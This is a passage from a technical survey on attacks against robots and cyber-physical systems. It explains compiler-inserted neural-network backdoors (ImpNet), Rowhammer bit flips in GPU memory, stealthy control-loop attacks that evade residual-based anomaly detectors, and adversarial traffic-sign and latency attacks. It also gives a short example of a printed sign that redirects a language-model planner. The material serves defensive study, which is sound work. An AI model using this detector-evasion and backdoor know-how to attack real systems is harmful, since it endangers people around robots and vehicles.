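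A low score suggests missing defences, but it doesn't prove that someone can break into the robot. Surve and colleagues knew of no major, publicly documented cyberattack on a humanoid. Alshammari and colleagues found flaws in a real delivery robot's software, but these were in an app, not in firmware.

Manufacturers increasingly send updates over the internet. *From bits to atoms* groups these update channels with the cloud services that train models and connect them to a fleet, all in one layer. A single malicious update could reach every robot a manufacturer has sold. The usual remedy is for the manufacturer to sign each update and the robot to reject any without a valid signature. This works well against someone who alters the file on its way to the robot, but not against someone who has stolen the signing key.

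A signature is less informative when the update contains a model. If staged scenes have poisoned the snapshots used for fine-tuning, the company will unknowingly sign a poisoned model. Each robot will then install it after verifying who sent the update and that nobody has altered it.

### A backdoor added by the compiler

A robot's chip usually can't run a trained model directly, so a compiler first translates the model into machine code, often rearranging the calculations to make them faster. In 1984 Ken Thompson showed that a compiler can insert behaviour that appears nowhere in a program's source code. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) showed that a compiler can do the same to a neural network.

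The attack was demonstrated on TVM, a widely used machine-learning compiler. The altered compiler adds a step to the finished program that checks the input for a trigger. The program gives the attacker's answer if the trigger is present and the original model's answer otherwise. The source model's training data, architecture and weights are all clean, so an engineer could inspect them all and find nothing. Retraining the model doesn't help if the engineer uses the same compiler again.

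The trigger is a pattern of repetition. The attacker chooses a sequence of ones and zeros, $s_1, \ldots, s_M$, and the backdoor activates if the input $x$ contains some value $A$, starting from some position $\Delta$, such that

$$x_{i+\Delta} = A \;\text{ exactly when }\; s_i = 1, \qquad i = 1, \ldots, M.$$

With the short trigger sequence 1, 0, 0, 1, for example, any sentence that repeats a word after two other words would activate the backdoor. Real triggers are much longer, so they don't occur by accident. One version for text uses the spacing between occurrences of the word "and".

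Clifford and colleagues give the image trigger 300 bits of entropy. A defender who knew the general style would have about $2^{300}$, or $2 \times 10^{90}$, possibilities to search. The text trigger has only 22 bits, or about 4 million possibilities, but it did not occur anywhere in Wikipedia. The attack worked every time in their tests and did not affect normal inputs, so comparing the compiled model with the original on ordinary test data would not reveal the attack.

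The image version would probably be hard to use on a street. It needs pixels to match exactly, and sensor noise or a passing cloud would change a printed pattern's pixels before they reached the model. A customer's typed delivery request, however, can reach the planner unaltered, so the upgraded delivery robot may be more exposed to this attack than the prototype, which has no language model.

The attacker has to control the compiler or persuade the robot's maker to use a model that someone else has compiled. Supply-chain attacks of this kind happen. Clifford and colleagues mention a malicious dependency that someone added to PyTorch, a machine-learning framework downloaded more than 15 million times in the preceding month. They concluded in 2022 that nobody could yet reliably block ImpNet, and that a secure model needs a traceable history for its data, architecture, compiler and hardware.

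### Flipped bits in memory

Even a correctly compiled model can change while it is running. The robot keeps the model's weights in memory as bits, each stored as a small electrical charge. In a Rowhammer attack, a program flips some of these bits without writing to them, by reading neighbouring rows of memory so rapidly that charge leaks from the bits.

The effect depends on which bit flips. Many networks store each weight $w$ in a 16-bit format with a sign $s$, an exponent $e$ and a fraction $m$:

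$$w = (-1)^s \times 2^{\,e-15} \times \left(1 + \frac{m}{1024}\right).$$

A weight of 0.0625 has $e = 11$ and $m = 0$. Flipping the lowest bit of the fraction changes it to about 0.06256, which is unlikely to matter. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent adds 16 to $e$ and changes the weight to 4,096. The weight can then dominate the sums it enters, and the error spreads through the later layers.

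*DeepHammer* (2020) searched for the shortest chain of bit flips that would ruin a network. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on the memory of a separate graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large models. The attack found eight flippable bits in the four sections of memory tested on an NVIDIA A6000. A single flip in the highest exponent bit of a weight cut the average accuracy of five standard image classifiers from 71.26% to 0.08%, when random guessing among their 1,000 categories would score about 0.1%. Flips in a weight's fraction bits lowered accuracy by at most 0.02 percentage points on average.

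NVIDIA confirmed the problem and recommends error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the memory can repair a single bit flip and detect two. In tests by Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, ECC slowed machine-learning tasks on the A6000 by 3–10%. It also uses about 6.5% of the memory. They considered these losses acceptable for stopping their attack.

A year later, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), by members of the same group, showed that ECC was not enough. Its far more intensive attack produced 72,000 to 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte with ECC off, compared with about 16 for GPUHammer. Some of these flips were close enough together to defeat the correction. With ECC on, the A6000 had an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each one made the GPU unusable until someone reset it. The researchers also gained administrator-level control of the computer despite ECC. They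 reported the results to NVIDIA in April 2026, and the company asked them to wait until 25 August, when it planned to publish a security notice.

GPUHammer ruined a model's accuracy with ECC off, while GPUThor's attacks on ECC-protected memory crashed the GPU or took over the computer. If a GPU crash stopped output from the delivery robot's planner, the safety timer could halt the robot in the middle of a road.

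Neither attack is easy to use against a robot. The attacker must already be able to run programs on the same GPU, and both papers tested workstation cards, not the smaller computers that many robots carry. GPUHammer found no bit flips on two other NVIDIA GPUs, the A100 and the RTX 3080, although a stronger attack might cause some. A cloud service that runs the planners of many robots on shared GPUs is a more plausible target. Giving each customer a separate GPU or a separate part of its memory would prevent one customer from corrupting another's model this way.

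### Where ordinary remedies fall short

The NIST capability list, from the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, covers some of these attacks but not others. Two attacks on the same component can also end up in different places:

| Attack | Nearest capability in the NIST list | Usual remedy | What the remedy can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged steering message | None | Authentication and permissions for each topic | A malicious robot that keeps old permissions |
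| Forged camera message | Testing data control | Authentication and permissions for each topic | A genuine program that passes on a misleading image |
| Altered motor firmware | None | Signed firmware | A stolen signing key |
| Poisoned model in an update | Training data control | Signed updates | A model that the maker signed without knowing it was poisoned |
| Backdoor added by the compiler | No clear place | Checked and traceable compilers | A backdoor in a compiler that nobody has checked |
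| Flipped bit in a weight | Model control | ECC | Several flips close together |

The compiler attack is closest to source code control, but that capability covers the learning algorithm's code, and the compiler runs after learning has finished. Model control doesn't fit either, because ImpNet leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

A company can block both forged messages by properly authenticating its robot's programs, which requires no knowledge of machine learning. The NIST list separates the messages only because one of them reaches a model. This supports the reply that these are ordinary security problems.

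Learned models make attacks on the surrounding software, networks and hardware harder to notice. If someone corrupts an ordinary program, it often crashes or fails a test that specifies the correct result. A neural network with a damaged weight still returns an answer in the right format, and the maker has no complete list of correct answers to compare it with. The robot's other safeguards may then act on the network's answers as usual.

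Engineers can check a model's weights without knowing what its answers should be. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar mention defences that use checksums, short values calculated from the weights that change if the weights do. A robot could recalculate them while it runs and reload a clean copy of the model when they don't match. This would catch a flipped bit if the attacker couldn't also alter the stored checksum, but it wouldn't catch a compiler backdoor that leaves the weights unchanged. Checksums are also unsuitable for a robot that keeps learning as it works, because its weights change all the time and a checksum can't distinguish changes made by an attack from changes made by learning.

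## Attacks on the control loop

False position readings can slowly steer a robot off the pavement without altering its model, so a checksum of the model will not detect them. Control engineers have studied this kind of attack since the 2000s, mainly in water systems, chemical plants and power grids. Their threat models start with the physical process, and they recorded where an attacker gets in long before the recent surveys of robots did.

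### Attack points on a loop

In a control loop, sensors measure the plant, a controller works out a command from the measurements, and actuators such as motors carry it out. Cárdenas, Amin and Sastry (2008), in *Research Challenges for the Security of Control Systems*, describe the plant with two equations:

$$x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k + w_k, \qquad y_k = C x_k.$$

The state $x_k$ might be a robot's position and speed at step $k$. The command is $u_k$, the sensor readings are $y_k$, and $w_k$ covers disturbances and errors in the equations. $A$ describes how the state changes on its own, $B$ how commands change it, and $C$ which parts of it the sensors measure.

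An attacker can send the controller false readings, $\tilde{y}_k \neq y_k$, or send the actuators false commands, $\tilde{u}_k \neq u_k$. Cárdenas and colleagues call both deception. Their definition includes readings with the wrong timestamp, so it would cover Xiong and Chang's attack, which fed old camera images to a driving policy. An attacker can also block either channel, which is denial of service.

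The remaining attack point is the plant. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) adds a term $F f_k$ to the first equation for direct physical attacks on it. For the delivery robot, $f_k$ could represent a shove. The paper cites an experiment on an irrigation system in which the attacker pumped out water while falsifying the water-level readings.

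Larger systems have more layers, and so more places to attack. The slides *Towards a Theory of Resilient CPS Systems* number the attack points on a water canal from A0 to A6. A0 covers physical faults and unauthorised leaks, and A1 and A2 cover false or blocked signals in the layer that regulates the canal. The slides also list attacks that change a set-point, the controller's target value.

Real attackers have used the command channel without fooling a learned model. In 2000, a contractor's former employee attacked the sewage system of Maroochy Shire in Australia, flooding a park, a river and hotel grounds with about a million litres of sewage. According to Cárdenas and colleagues, the operators first suspected a leak and took months to discover that spoofed controllers were opening the valves. In 2008, a teenager in Poland switched tram tracks with a modified television remote control,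 causing four derailments and injuring twelve people.

The choice of sensor can matter as much as the choice of attack point. In *Attacks Against Process Control Systems*, Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues (2011) simulated a chemical reactor that normally runs at 2,700 kPa and becomes unsafe above 3,000 kPa. Their attacker controlled one sensor at a time. When the pressure sensor reported its lowest possible value, the controller partly closed a valve that releases gas, and the real pressure passed the limit after about 20 hours. Extreme false readings from two other sensors never made the reactor unsafe, though most taxonomies would put all three attacks in the same category.

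Blocking the signals had little effect. In 20 simulated runs, each with a 20-hour blockage, the pressure never exceeded 2,900 kPa. The controller kept using the last reading it had received, which stayed roughly right because the reactor was running steadily. This result doesn't apply to a moving robot. If the robot travels at 3 metres per second, its last position reading is wrong by 3 metres after one second.

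### Three kinds of resource

Teixeira and colleagues describe an attacker along three axes. Model knowledge is what the attacker knows in advance about the plant, the controller and the anomaly detector. Disclosure resources are the readings and commands the attacker can see during the attack. Disruption resources are the signals the attacker can change or block, along with any direct access to the plant.

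Describing an attacker's knowledge separately from their disclosure and disruption resources avoids the ambiguity of "black-box", which can refer to what the attacker doesn't know, what access they have, or both. An eavesdropper who reads every message on the robot's network has plenty of disclosure resources but no disruption resources. Someone with a radio jammer can disrupt communication but can't read the messages.

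An anomaly detector of the usual kind predicts each reading and raises an alarm if the actual reading is too far from the prediction. The difference is called the residual. An attack is stealthy if the residual stays below the alarm threshold throughout, and the main attacks in the paper differ in what the attacker needs to achieve this:

| Attack | Model knowledge | Disclosure | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
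| Denial of service | None | None | Blocks some channels |
| Replay | None for the replay itself | Records the readings to replay | Replaces those readings |
| Bias injection, a form of false-data attack | Long-run response of the loop and the detector | None | Changes some readings or commands |
| Zero-dynamics | Exact plant equations | None | Changes the actuator commands |
| Covert | Plant, controller and detector | Readings and commands | Changes all readings and commands |

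In a replay attack, the attacker records normal readings and later plays them back while manipulating the plant. The Stuxnet malware, which infected industrial controllers in Iran, could do this.

A zero-dynamics attack uses commands that don't affect any sensor reading while they move an unmeasured part of the state away from normal. The commands follow the pattern $a_k = g\nu^k$, where the plant's equations determine the direction $g$ and the growth factor $\nu$. The attack fades if $\nu$ is 0.8, but if $\nu$ is 1.2, the false command is about 38 times larger after 20 steps. Some plants have no growing pattern, so this attack can't do them much harm.

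A covert attacker adds commands, calculates their effect on the sensor readings and subtracts it. For example, the attacker could move the delivery robot a metre to the left and shift every position reading a metre to the right. The readings sent to the detector would then show the robot exactly where it should be. Covert attacks require the most resources of any attack in the table.

Teixeira and colleagues tried four of these attacks on a laboratory system of four connected water tanks, two pumps and two sensors. Blocking 90% of the sensor messages had no significant effect on the water levels while the system was holding steady. In the replay attack, they falsified one sensor and emptied a tank over about 80 seconds without triggering an alarm. The bias injection moved a sensor reading and a pump command 5% of the remaining distance towards their false values at each step. This made a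 tank overflow after about 155 seconds, also without triggering an alarm.

The detector caught the zero-dynamics attack too late. One tank was empty about 25 seconds after the attack began. A pump then reached its limit, the plant stopped following the equations the attack relied on, and the residual jumped. This would count as a successful defence in a test that recorded only whether the alarm sounded.

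Replay needs wide access, even though it looks like the easiest stealthy attack in the table. If the attacker replays only some sensors, their readings may contradict those from the rest. The water thief avoided this only by knowing enough about the tanks to choose a theft that only the falsified sensor would have detected. In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020) found that replay raised more alarms than it prevented when the attacker could alter fewer than 95% of the measurements.

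### Knowing the plant

In control engineering, "the model" means a description of the plant, such as the matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$. The delivery robot's model includes the robot's mass, how quickly its motors respond and how far it turns for a given steering command. This model contains no neural network, so even a robot that has never used machine learning can have one.

The same attacker can therefore rank high on one scale of knowledge and low on the other. An attacker who has only the weights of the robot's sign classifier is white-box to a machine-learning researcher but has almost no model knowledge on the scale of Teixeira and colleagues. The reverse is true of a mechanic who knows only the motors, the steering controller and the alarm threshold. In *SpecGuard*, a study of drones and rovers, Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024) call an attacker who knows the vehicle's hardware and software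 "white-box", which would cover both kinds of knowledge.

Plant knowledge is hard to keep secret. Makers of industrial control systems sell tools that estimate $A$, $B$ and $C$ from recorded inputs and outputs, and an attacker who rents a delivery robot could estimate them in much the same way by driving it around a car park. The robot's maker can replace leaked weights by retraining, but can't easily change the mass or wheels of every robot in a fleet.

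A zero-dynamics attack depends on exact cancellation, so the attacker needs exact knowledge of the robot's dynamics. A full load increases the prototype delivery robot's mass by a third. Equations derived from measurements of an empty robot would therefore be somewhat wrong for a loaded one, and the error could spoil the attack. An attacker who adds a slow bias needs much less precision.

Some detectors have since replaced physical equations with a neural network that has learned which combinations of readings are normal. Erba and colleagues studied attacks on these detectors and divided Biggio and Roli's list of what an attacker may know about a learned model into two parts. The first covers the plant's data, including which readings the attacker can see and which they can change. The second covers the detector's algorithm and parameters.

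In this scheme, a white-box attacker knows the detector completely, while a black-box attacker knows only that it uses deep learning. The black-box attacker can't send test queries, because a failed attempt could set off the alarm. This makes the attacker weaker than most black-box attackers in research on image classifiers. Neither attacker needs the plant's equations, because both can learn what normal readings look like by watching them.

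On data from a real water-distribution system, Erba and colleagues changed 4 of 82 sensors and reduced the detector's recall, the share of attack data it flagged, from 0.68 to 0.12. A threat model that covered only the attacker's knowledge of $A$, $B$ and $C$ would have underestimated this attacker.

### A position error that grows without an alarm

The bias attack is simple enough to work through for the delivery robot. Let $x_k$ be the robot's true sideways position, in metres to the right of its planned line. The robot keeps an estimate $\hat{x}_k$ in a program called an observer, which first predicts the effect of the steering command $u_k$ and then corrects the prediction with the position sensor's reading $y_k$:

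$$\hat{x}_{k+1} = \hat{x}_k + u_k + L r_k, \qquad r_k = y_k - \hat{x}_k.$$

The gain $L$ sets how much of the residual $r_k$ the observer corrects at each step. In this example, $L = 0.2$, the alarm sounds when the residual exceeds 0.5 m, and there is no noise.

If an attacker suddenly shifts the reading by 1 m, the residual is 1 m and the alarm sounds at once. A patient attacker instead adds an offset that grows by $s$ at each step, so that $y_k = x_k + sk$. The robot really does move by $u_k$, so the next residual is

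$$r_{k+1} = \left(x_k + u_k + s(k+1)\right) - \left(\hat{x}_k + u_k + L r_k\right) = (1 - L)\,r_k + s.$$

The steering command cancels out. Starting from $r_0 = 0$, the residual rises towards the value at which each correction exactly matches the new offset:

$$r_k = \frac{s}{L}\left(1 - (1-L)^k\right) \longrightarrow \frac{s}{L}.$$

With $s = 0.08$ m, the limit is 0.4 m, which is below the alarm threshold. The error in the estimate is the total offset minus the residual:

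| Step | False offset | Residual | Error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 m | 0.08 m | 0 m |
| 5 | 0.40 m | 0.27 m | 0.13 m |
| 10 | 0.80 m | 0.36 m | 0.44 m |
| 20 | 1.60 m | 0.40 m | 1.20 m |
| 50 | 4.00 m | 0.40 m | 3.60 m |

After 50 steps, the estimate is wrong by about 3.6 m and no alarm has sounded. If the controller keeps the estimate on the planned line, the robot is about 3.6 m to the left of that line, quite possibly in the road. The attacker needs only rough values of $L$ and the threshold, since any $s$ below $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$ m per step works.

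Lowering $L$ to 0.05 would cut the attacker's limit to 0.025 m per step, but it would also cause false alarms. On sloping pavement, for example, the robot might slide 3 cm further to the right at each step than the observer predicts. The residual would then follow the same recursion, with the slide in place of $s$, and approach $0.03/0.05 = 0.6$ m, which would set off the alarm without an attack.

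The same comparison shows why the residual alone is poor evidence. A real slide of 8 cm per step and a false offset of 8 cm per step, with $L = 0.2$, both produce a residual of 0.4 m, but the estimate stays within 0.4 m of the truth during the slide, while its error keeps growing under the false offset. Cardenas (2021), in *Cyber-Physical Systems Security*, notes more generally that engineers design fault detection for independent, non-malicious failures, so an attacker who knows about it can choose errors it will accept.

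A detector with a memory does better. Cárdenas and colleagues used a running total that grows whenever the residual exceeds a small allowance $b$, shrinks when it doesn't, and never falls below zero:

$$S_k = \max\left(0,\; S_{k-1} + |r_k| - b\right).$$

With an allowance of 0.2 m and an alarm when the total exceeds 2 m, this detector catches the attack at step 17, when the estimate is wrong by about 1 m. An attacker who knows the allowance can slow down to 0.04 m per step. The residual then never exceeds 0.2 m and the total stays at zero, but the detector has roughly halved the attacker's speed, so pushing the robot 3.6 m off its line takes 95 steps.

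The drift is possible only because the observer corrects itself with the false readings. In the equations that Cárdenas and colleagues use, the prediction comes from the plant model and the commands alone. An attacker who wants to stay hidden for $n$ steps can then add a constant bias of at most $\tau/n + b$, where $\tau$ is the alarm level for the running total. With the same allowance and alarm level, the limit is 0.24 m for 50 steps. But a robot that never corrected its prediction would soon lose track of its position, because every small wheel slip would add to the error. It is more practical to use a second position source that the attacker can't reach, such as LiDAR scans matched to a map.

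Dash and colleagues apply the distinction between sudden and stealthy attacks to drones and rovers, and focus on recovery. In one of their tests, a drone using an earlier recovery method didn't crash during a GPS attack, but it left the area where it was allowed to fly. Their own method rewards a learned controller for obeying such limits, and it recovered the vehicle in 92.1% of simulated attacks. In the version that recovered faster, the new controller takes over only when a detector reports an attack, so a bias that stays below the detector's threshold would never activate it.

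### Attacking a state machine with learned parts

Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026) try to connect the two traditions in *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*. They consider machines whose decisions follow an explicit state machine, a list of situations with rules for moving between them. Their example is a self-driving car that can be stopped, accelerating, keeping its lane, decelerating, passing or parking. Learned models influence each change of state. For instance, a lane detector matters on the motorway and a curb detector during parking.

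The attacker wants to bring the car into a chosen state $s^\dagger$, such as stopped, as soon as possible. Choi and colleagues split the attacker's knowledge in two. The attacker knows the whole state machine but knows the learned models only through a probability, $\alpha_{s,a}$, that an attack in state $s$ will make the car take action $a$. The attacker also has an estimate, $P(a \mid s)$, of what the car does when left alone. If the attacker aims for action $a^\dagger$, the chance of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

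$$\tilde{T}(s, a^\dagger, s') = \alpha_{s,a^\dagger}\,\mathbf{1}[T(s,a^\dagger) = s'] + (1 - \alpha_{s,a^\dagger}) \sum_{a} P(a \mid s)\,\mathbf{1}[T(s,a) = s'],$$

where $T(s,a)$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. The first part covers a successful attack and the second covers a failed one, after which the car behaves as usual. Together with a reward for reaching $s^\dagger$, these probabilities form a Markov decision process, a standard type of planning problem. Solving it gives the attacker the best action to aim for in every state.

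Planning ahead helps the attacker choose a first step. Suppose an attacker wants to stop the delivery robot and can first try to make it either slow down or replan its route. Slowing it down works half the time, but stopping the slowed robot works only 20% of the time, so the overall chance of success is $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$. Making it replan works 30% of the time, and stopping it after that works 80% of the time, which gives 0.24. If we ignore what happens after a failed attempt, the attacker should start by making the robot replan, even though that step is less likely to work than slowing it down.

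Choi and colleagues reach the same conclusion for three versions of their car. In the first, the best attack during lane keeping depends on how easily the attacker could later stop the car from decelerating or parking, even though lane keeping may share no sensors with those manoeuvres. (They write that the attacker favours the route with the smaller chance of success, but this must be a slip, since in their equations the attacker favours the larger.) In the second, the car is cautious, so faking a minor obstacle is enough. In the third, the car prefers to drive round obstacles, so the attacker has to fake a blockage across several lanes.

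These are arguments about a diagram, and the paper reports no success rates measured on a real or simulated vehicle. It is explicitly work in progress, with code promised after publication. The paper also lists several simplifications. An attack's probability of success in each state is fixed, whatever the camera sees, and a failed attack never produces a third action that neither side intended. Real failures are probably also linked, because a fake obstacle that doesn't fool the camera in one frame is unlikely to fool it in the next.

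The split in knowledge is still useful because an attacker can often work out a robot's state machine from a manual or by watching the robot, without knowing anything about its weights. Neither "white-box" nor "black-box" describes that attacker well. The method is less useful against a robot with a single VLA, which has no explicit list of states to plan over.

### Learned perception and language

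In the control equations, a sensor reading is a number with a known relation to the state, $y_k = C x_k$, but no such matrix $C$ relates a camera image to the state. When someone puts a sticker on a sign, the camera records the scene accurately, nobody has altered a message and the robot's dynamics are unchanged, so the sticker doesn't clearly belong to any of the four attack points.

An engineer could treat the camera and the sign classifier as a single sensor that outputs the name of the sign. The sticker then causes a false reading. How easily an attacker can cause it depends on the classifier's weights, but model knowledge in the attack space of Teixeira and colleagues covers only the plant, the controller and the detector, so it leaves out what the attacker knows about those weights.

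Learned models also do not respond in proportion to the size of a change in their input. In a linear loop, doubling a false offset doubles its effect, which is why the limits in the worked example are simple. A classifier's output can stay the same after one change to an image and switch from "stop" to "30 km/h" after a slightly larger one. Limits calculated for a linear controller cannot be used to predict how large a change causes that switch.

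Poisoning does not fit naturally on the three axes either. The equations describe a plant and controller already running, and they assume that the defender's version of $A$, $B$ and $C$ has not been tampered with. If a detector learns normal behaviour from data that an attacker has altered, its predictions may be wrong in the attacker's favour from the start.

Language is the largest gap. A detector can compare a position reading with a prediction because physics limits where a robot can be a tenth of a second later, but nothing comparable predicts what a wall should say. The printed instruction to leave all parcels beneath it works most like a changed set-point, except that the planner changes the goal itself after reading the sign, so the attacker never touches the software that stores the robot's goals. Every later reading and command is genuine, so the residuals stay small as the robot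 drives safely to the wrong place.

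## From a wrong model output to a physical accident

Control engineers judge an attack by its effect on the physical system, but researchers who attack neural networks often measure only the network's output. Whether that output is correct does not by itself determine whether an accident happens. A delivery robot that fails to detect a stop sign may still stop because it recognised the same sign a second earlier. It may also drive in front of a car if its network's outputs are all correct but arrive too late.

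### Coding the output and the outcome

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues built their taxonomy of attacks on vehicles around this gap. They define a system-level failure as behaviour that departs from the vehicle's functional or safety requirements, and they record it separately from the neural network's error. They coded 21 papers in twelve categories, which this table applies to the sticker on a sign:

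| Category | Value for the sticker |
|---|---|
| Application domain | Delivery robot |
| Model under attack | Sign classifier |
| System under attack | The robot's full software, simulated or real |
| Attack scenario | Approaching a crossing |
| Attacked target | The sign |
| Attacker's capability | Changing the environment |
| Attack type | Evasion |
| Attacker's knowledge | Black-box for both the model and the system |
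| Attack and error specificity | Signs only, and one chosen wrong answer |
| Failure specificity | The robot should enter the road |
| Model-level result | Misclassification |
| System-level result | Ignoring a sign |

In the 21 papers, wrong steering angles usually took the vehicle off its path. Missed or imaginary objects led to crashes or sudden changes of speed. Some attackers chose an error because it would cause a particular accident, while others caused any error they could and watched what the vehicle did.

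The coverage is uneven, with eighteen papers on cars and three on drones. The search terms included robots, partly to find delivery robots, but no paper on delivery robots met the criteria. Most of the attacks target perception, one targets prediction and planning, and none targets a learned model for localisation or control. The search also ended in January 2024, before most of the work on VLAs was published.

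The taxonomy by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues shows how attacks can end in accidents, but not how often they do, because of how they chose the papers. They began with 9,748 search results and read 50 papers in full. They then dropped papers that tested an attack only on a dataset and papers that ran one on a vehicle without reporting that the vehicle failed.

### Stop signs that a detector misses and a car obeys

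Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured how often attacks on stop signs make a car break the law. They printed signs carrying three published attacks and filmed them on a real road at distances from 45 metres down to 4. From the footage, they measured how often each of four object detectors missed the sign at each distance. They then deleted the sign from a simulated car's detections at those rates and let the car's tracker, planner and brakes respond. They ran each test ten times at each speed, between 25 and 35 mph (40–56 km/h).

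The attacks hid the sign between 5.2% and 71.2% of the time, averaged over distance. But at speeds where the car reliably obeyed the unaltered sign, it never crossed the stop line under attack.

The explanation is the tracker, which links detections from one frame to the next. It starts to follow an object after several detections in a row and drops it only after several misses in a row. To make the car run the sign, an attack has to cause an unbroken series of misses before the car reaches its braking distance. At 30 mph that distance was about 15 metres, and between 15 and 20 metres one detector still found the altered sign in 90.4% of frames. Suppose the tracker drops a sign after six misses, and each miss is independent. The chance that six given frames are all misses is then

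$$(1 - 0.904)^6 \approx 0.0000008,$$

or less than one in a million. Even if the detector missed the sign in 65% of frames, the chance would be only about 8%.

The 71.2% figure also overstates the attack's effect. It averages nine distance ranges, and in the five beyond 20 metres the detector, YOLOv2, never found the unaltered sign either. Averaged the same way, YOLOv2 missed the unaltered sign 66.4% of the time, so the attack added only about five percentage points.

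Wang, Luo and colleagues then designed a better attack using what they knew about the car. Earlier attackers had optimised their patterns over a range of sign sizes, treating each size as equally common. A camera on a moving car records far more images of small, distant signs. If the real sign has width $L$, the camera has focal length $f$ and the distance is $D$, the sign's width in the image is

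$$s = \frac{Lf}{D}.$$

At constant speed, each size $s$ therefore appears with a frequency proportional to $1/s^2$. For example, a car travelling at 25 mph and recording 20 frames a second takes about 36 frames to go from 40 metres to 20, but only 9 to go from 10 to 5. The new attack used these frequencies and concentrated on distances at which the car could still stop, because a miss closer than that makes no difference.

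With both changes, the violation rate rose from zero to about 70% on average. For the YOLOv2 attack, changing only the size frequencies raised violations at 25 mph from 0% to 90%, but average success only from 71.2% to 74.2%. Average success, the usual measure, can therefore be misleading, because the two versions look nearly equal when ranked by it.

The older attacks could still do harm. In further tests at 35 mph with gentle braking, one of them caused violations in 20% of runs with the tracker settings of Baidu Apollo, a driving system, and in 50% with those of another, Autoware. Hard braking prevented every violation. An older attack that uses a printed T-shirt to hide a pedestrian caused collisions in about 47% of runs across three detectors and three speeds. The simulation may also have made tracking easier, because it deleted detections at random. A real detector that misses a sign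 in one frame will probably miss it in the next, which makes long series of misses more likely.

### Commercial cars that store what they detect

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported in 2019 that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial car's perception system in real driving. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether such results hold for other cars. They borrowed or rented four recent car models from popular brands and reproduced three attacks that hide signs from detection. They designed the attack patterns using two public detectors because they had no access to the cars' software.

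The researchers tested the cars at 5 mph on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed to react to it. Of 30 combinations of attack, surrogate model, car and sign, 28 failed in all three attempts. The other two worked every time, and both hid a stop sign from the same car. The success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between models in the original papers. The tests measured only what the cars displayed, so they don't show whether any of the cars would have braked.

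Wang, Xie and colleagues suspected that the cars were storing earlier detections. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Trackers typically keep an object for less than three seconds, but these cars kept the sign until they had passed its position.

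Storage makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Suppose the car has $m$ separate chances to store a sign as it approaches, and the attack succeeds at each with probability $x$. The chances of success for the whole approach are

$$P_{\text{hide}} = x^m, \qquad P_{\text{fake}} = 1 - (1-x)^m.$$

With $x = 0.5$ and $m = 5$, hiding a sign works 3% of the time and faking one works 97%. The estimate for $m$ is $d/(vt)$, where $d$ is the distance at which the detector first finds a sign, $v$ is the car's speed and $t$ is the time the car needs to store a detection. The full formula lets $x$ vary with distance. Applying it to the three hiding attacks, with attackers who had full knowledge of the detector, lowered the success rates from 47.5–87.1% to 5.2–45.1%.

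Storage probably doesn't fully explain why three of the four cars resisted the attacks. The one car without it resisted all six attacks tried on it, and the only car affected by any attack had it. The three unaffected cars may have had detectors on which these patterns didn't work, though four cars are too few to settle the matter.

A robot's designer also has to consider what happens when the stored information is false. If the delivery robot kept obstacles in memory until it had driven past them, one false LiDAR return could hold it in place long after the attacker switched off the laser.

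### Correct answers that arrive too late

The tracker and the stored signs keep an occasional wrong output from changing the car's behaviour, but they offer less protection when every output is late. In *Impact Analysis of Inference Time Attack of Perception Sensors on Autonomous Vehicles*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked a detector that lists the objects in an image one at a time, much as a language model writes a sentence, and stops when it produces an end marker. Their altered images made the end marker less likely, so the detector kept running and its processing time rose from about 0.1 seconds to 3 seconds.

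At 35 mph, a car travels 47 metres in 3 seconds, more than twice its braking distance of about 20 metres in the stop-sign simulation. The delivery robot moves more slowly, but a nearby car at 50 km/h covers about 42 metres in the same time, so a report that the road is empty could be correct when made and dangerously out of date 3 seconds later.

Software can compensate for some delay by predicting where objects have moved. In this study, the simulated car's software predicted positions as if other vehicles kept a constant speed. If a vehicle ahead travelling at 15 metres per second brakes hard, at 6 metres per second squared, it stops after about 19 metres. After 3 seconds, the prediction would place it 45 metres from where it started braking.

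Chen and colleagues limited each pixel's change to 0.03, the same budget as in the earlier example of a norm-bounded test. That test could therefore cover the altered image, but it is usually scored by counting wrong labels, which would miss the delay. In simulations of a junction with traffic lights, they found that the attack could endanger the car and other road users, and that the best attack depended on when the delay began and how long it lasted. They assumed an attacker with complete knowledge of the detector. The manuscript dates from 2023, and a detector that does a fixed amount of work per image would not have this particular weakness.

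Other designs can still be slow to respond. SlowTrack, one of the 21 attacks in the taxonomy by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, fills the image with false detections. This slows both the detector and the tracker, the component that compensated for an occasional missed stop sign. The attack made vehicles crash 95% of the time. The taxonomy's four kinds of model-level result (wrong steering angle, misdetection, misclassification and wrong decision) don't include delay, so the paper discusses SlowTrack with the attacks that cause misdetection.

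How much delay a machine can tolerate depends on what it is doing. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of robots that learn, that a robot can plan slowly and still make fast corrections when it touches something. A robot can also carry out one sequence of movements while it computes the next, but its designer then has to decide when a new observation should interrupt the current sequence.

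### Freezing and drift

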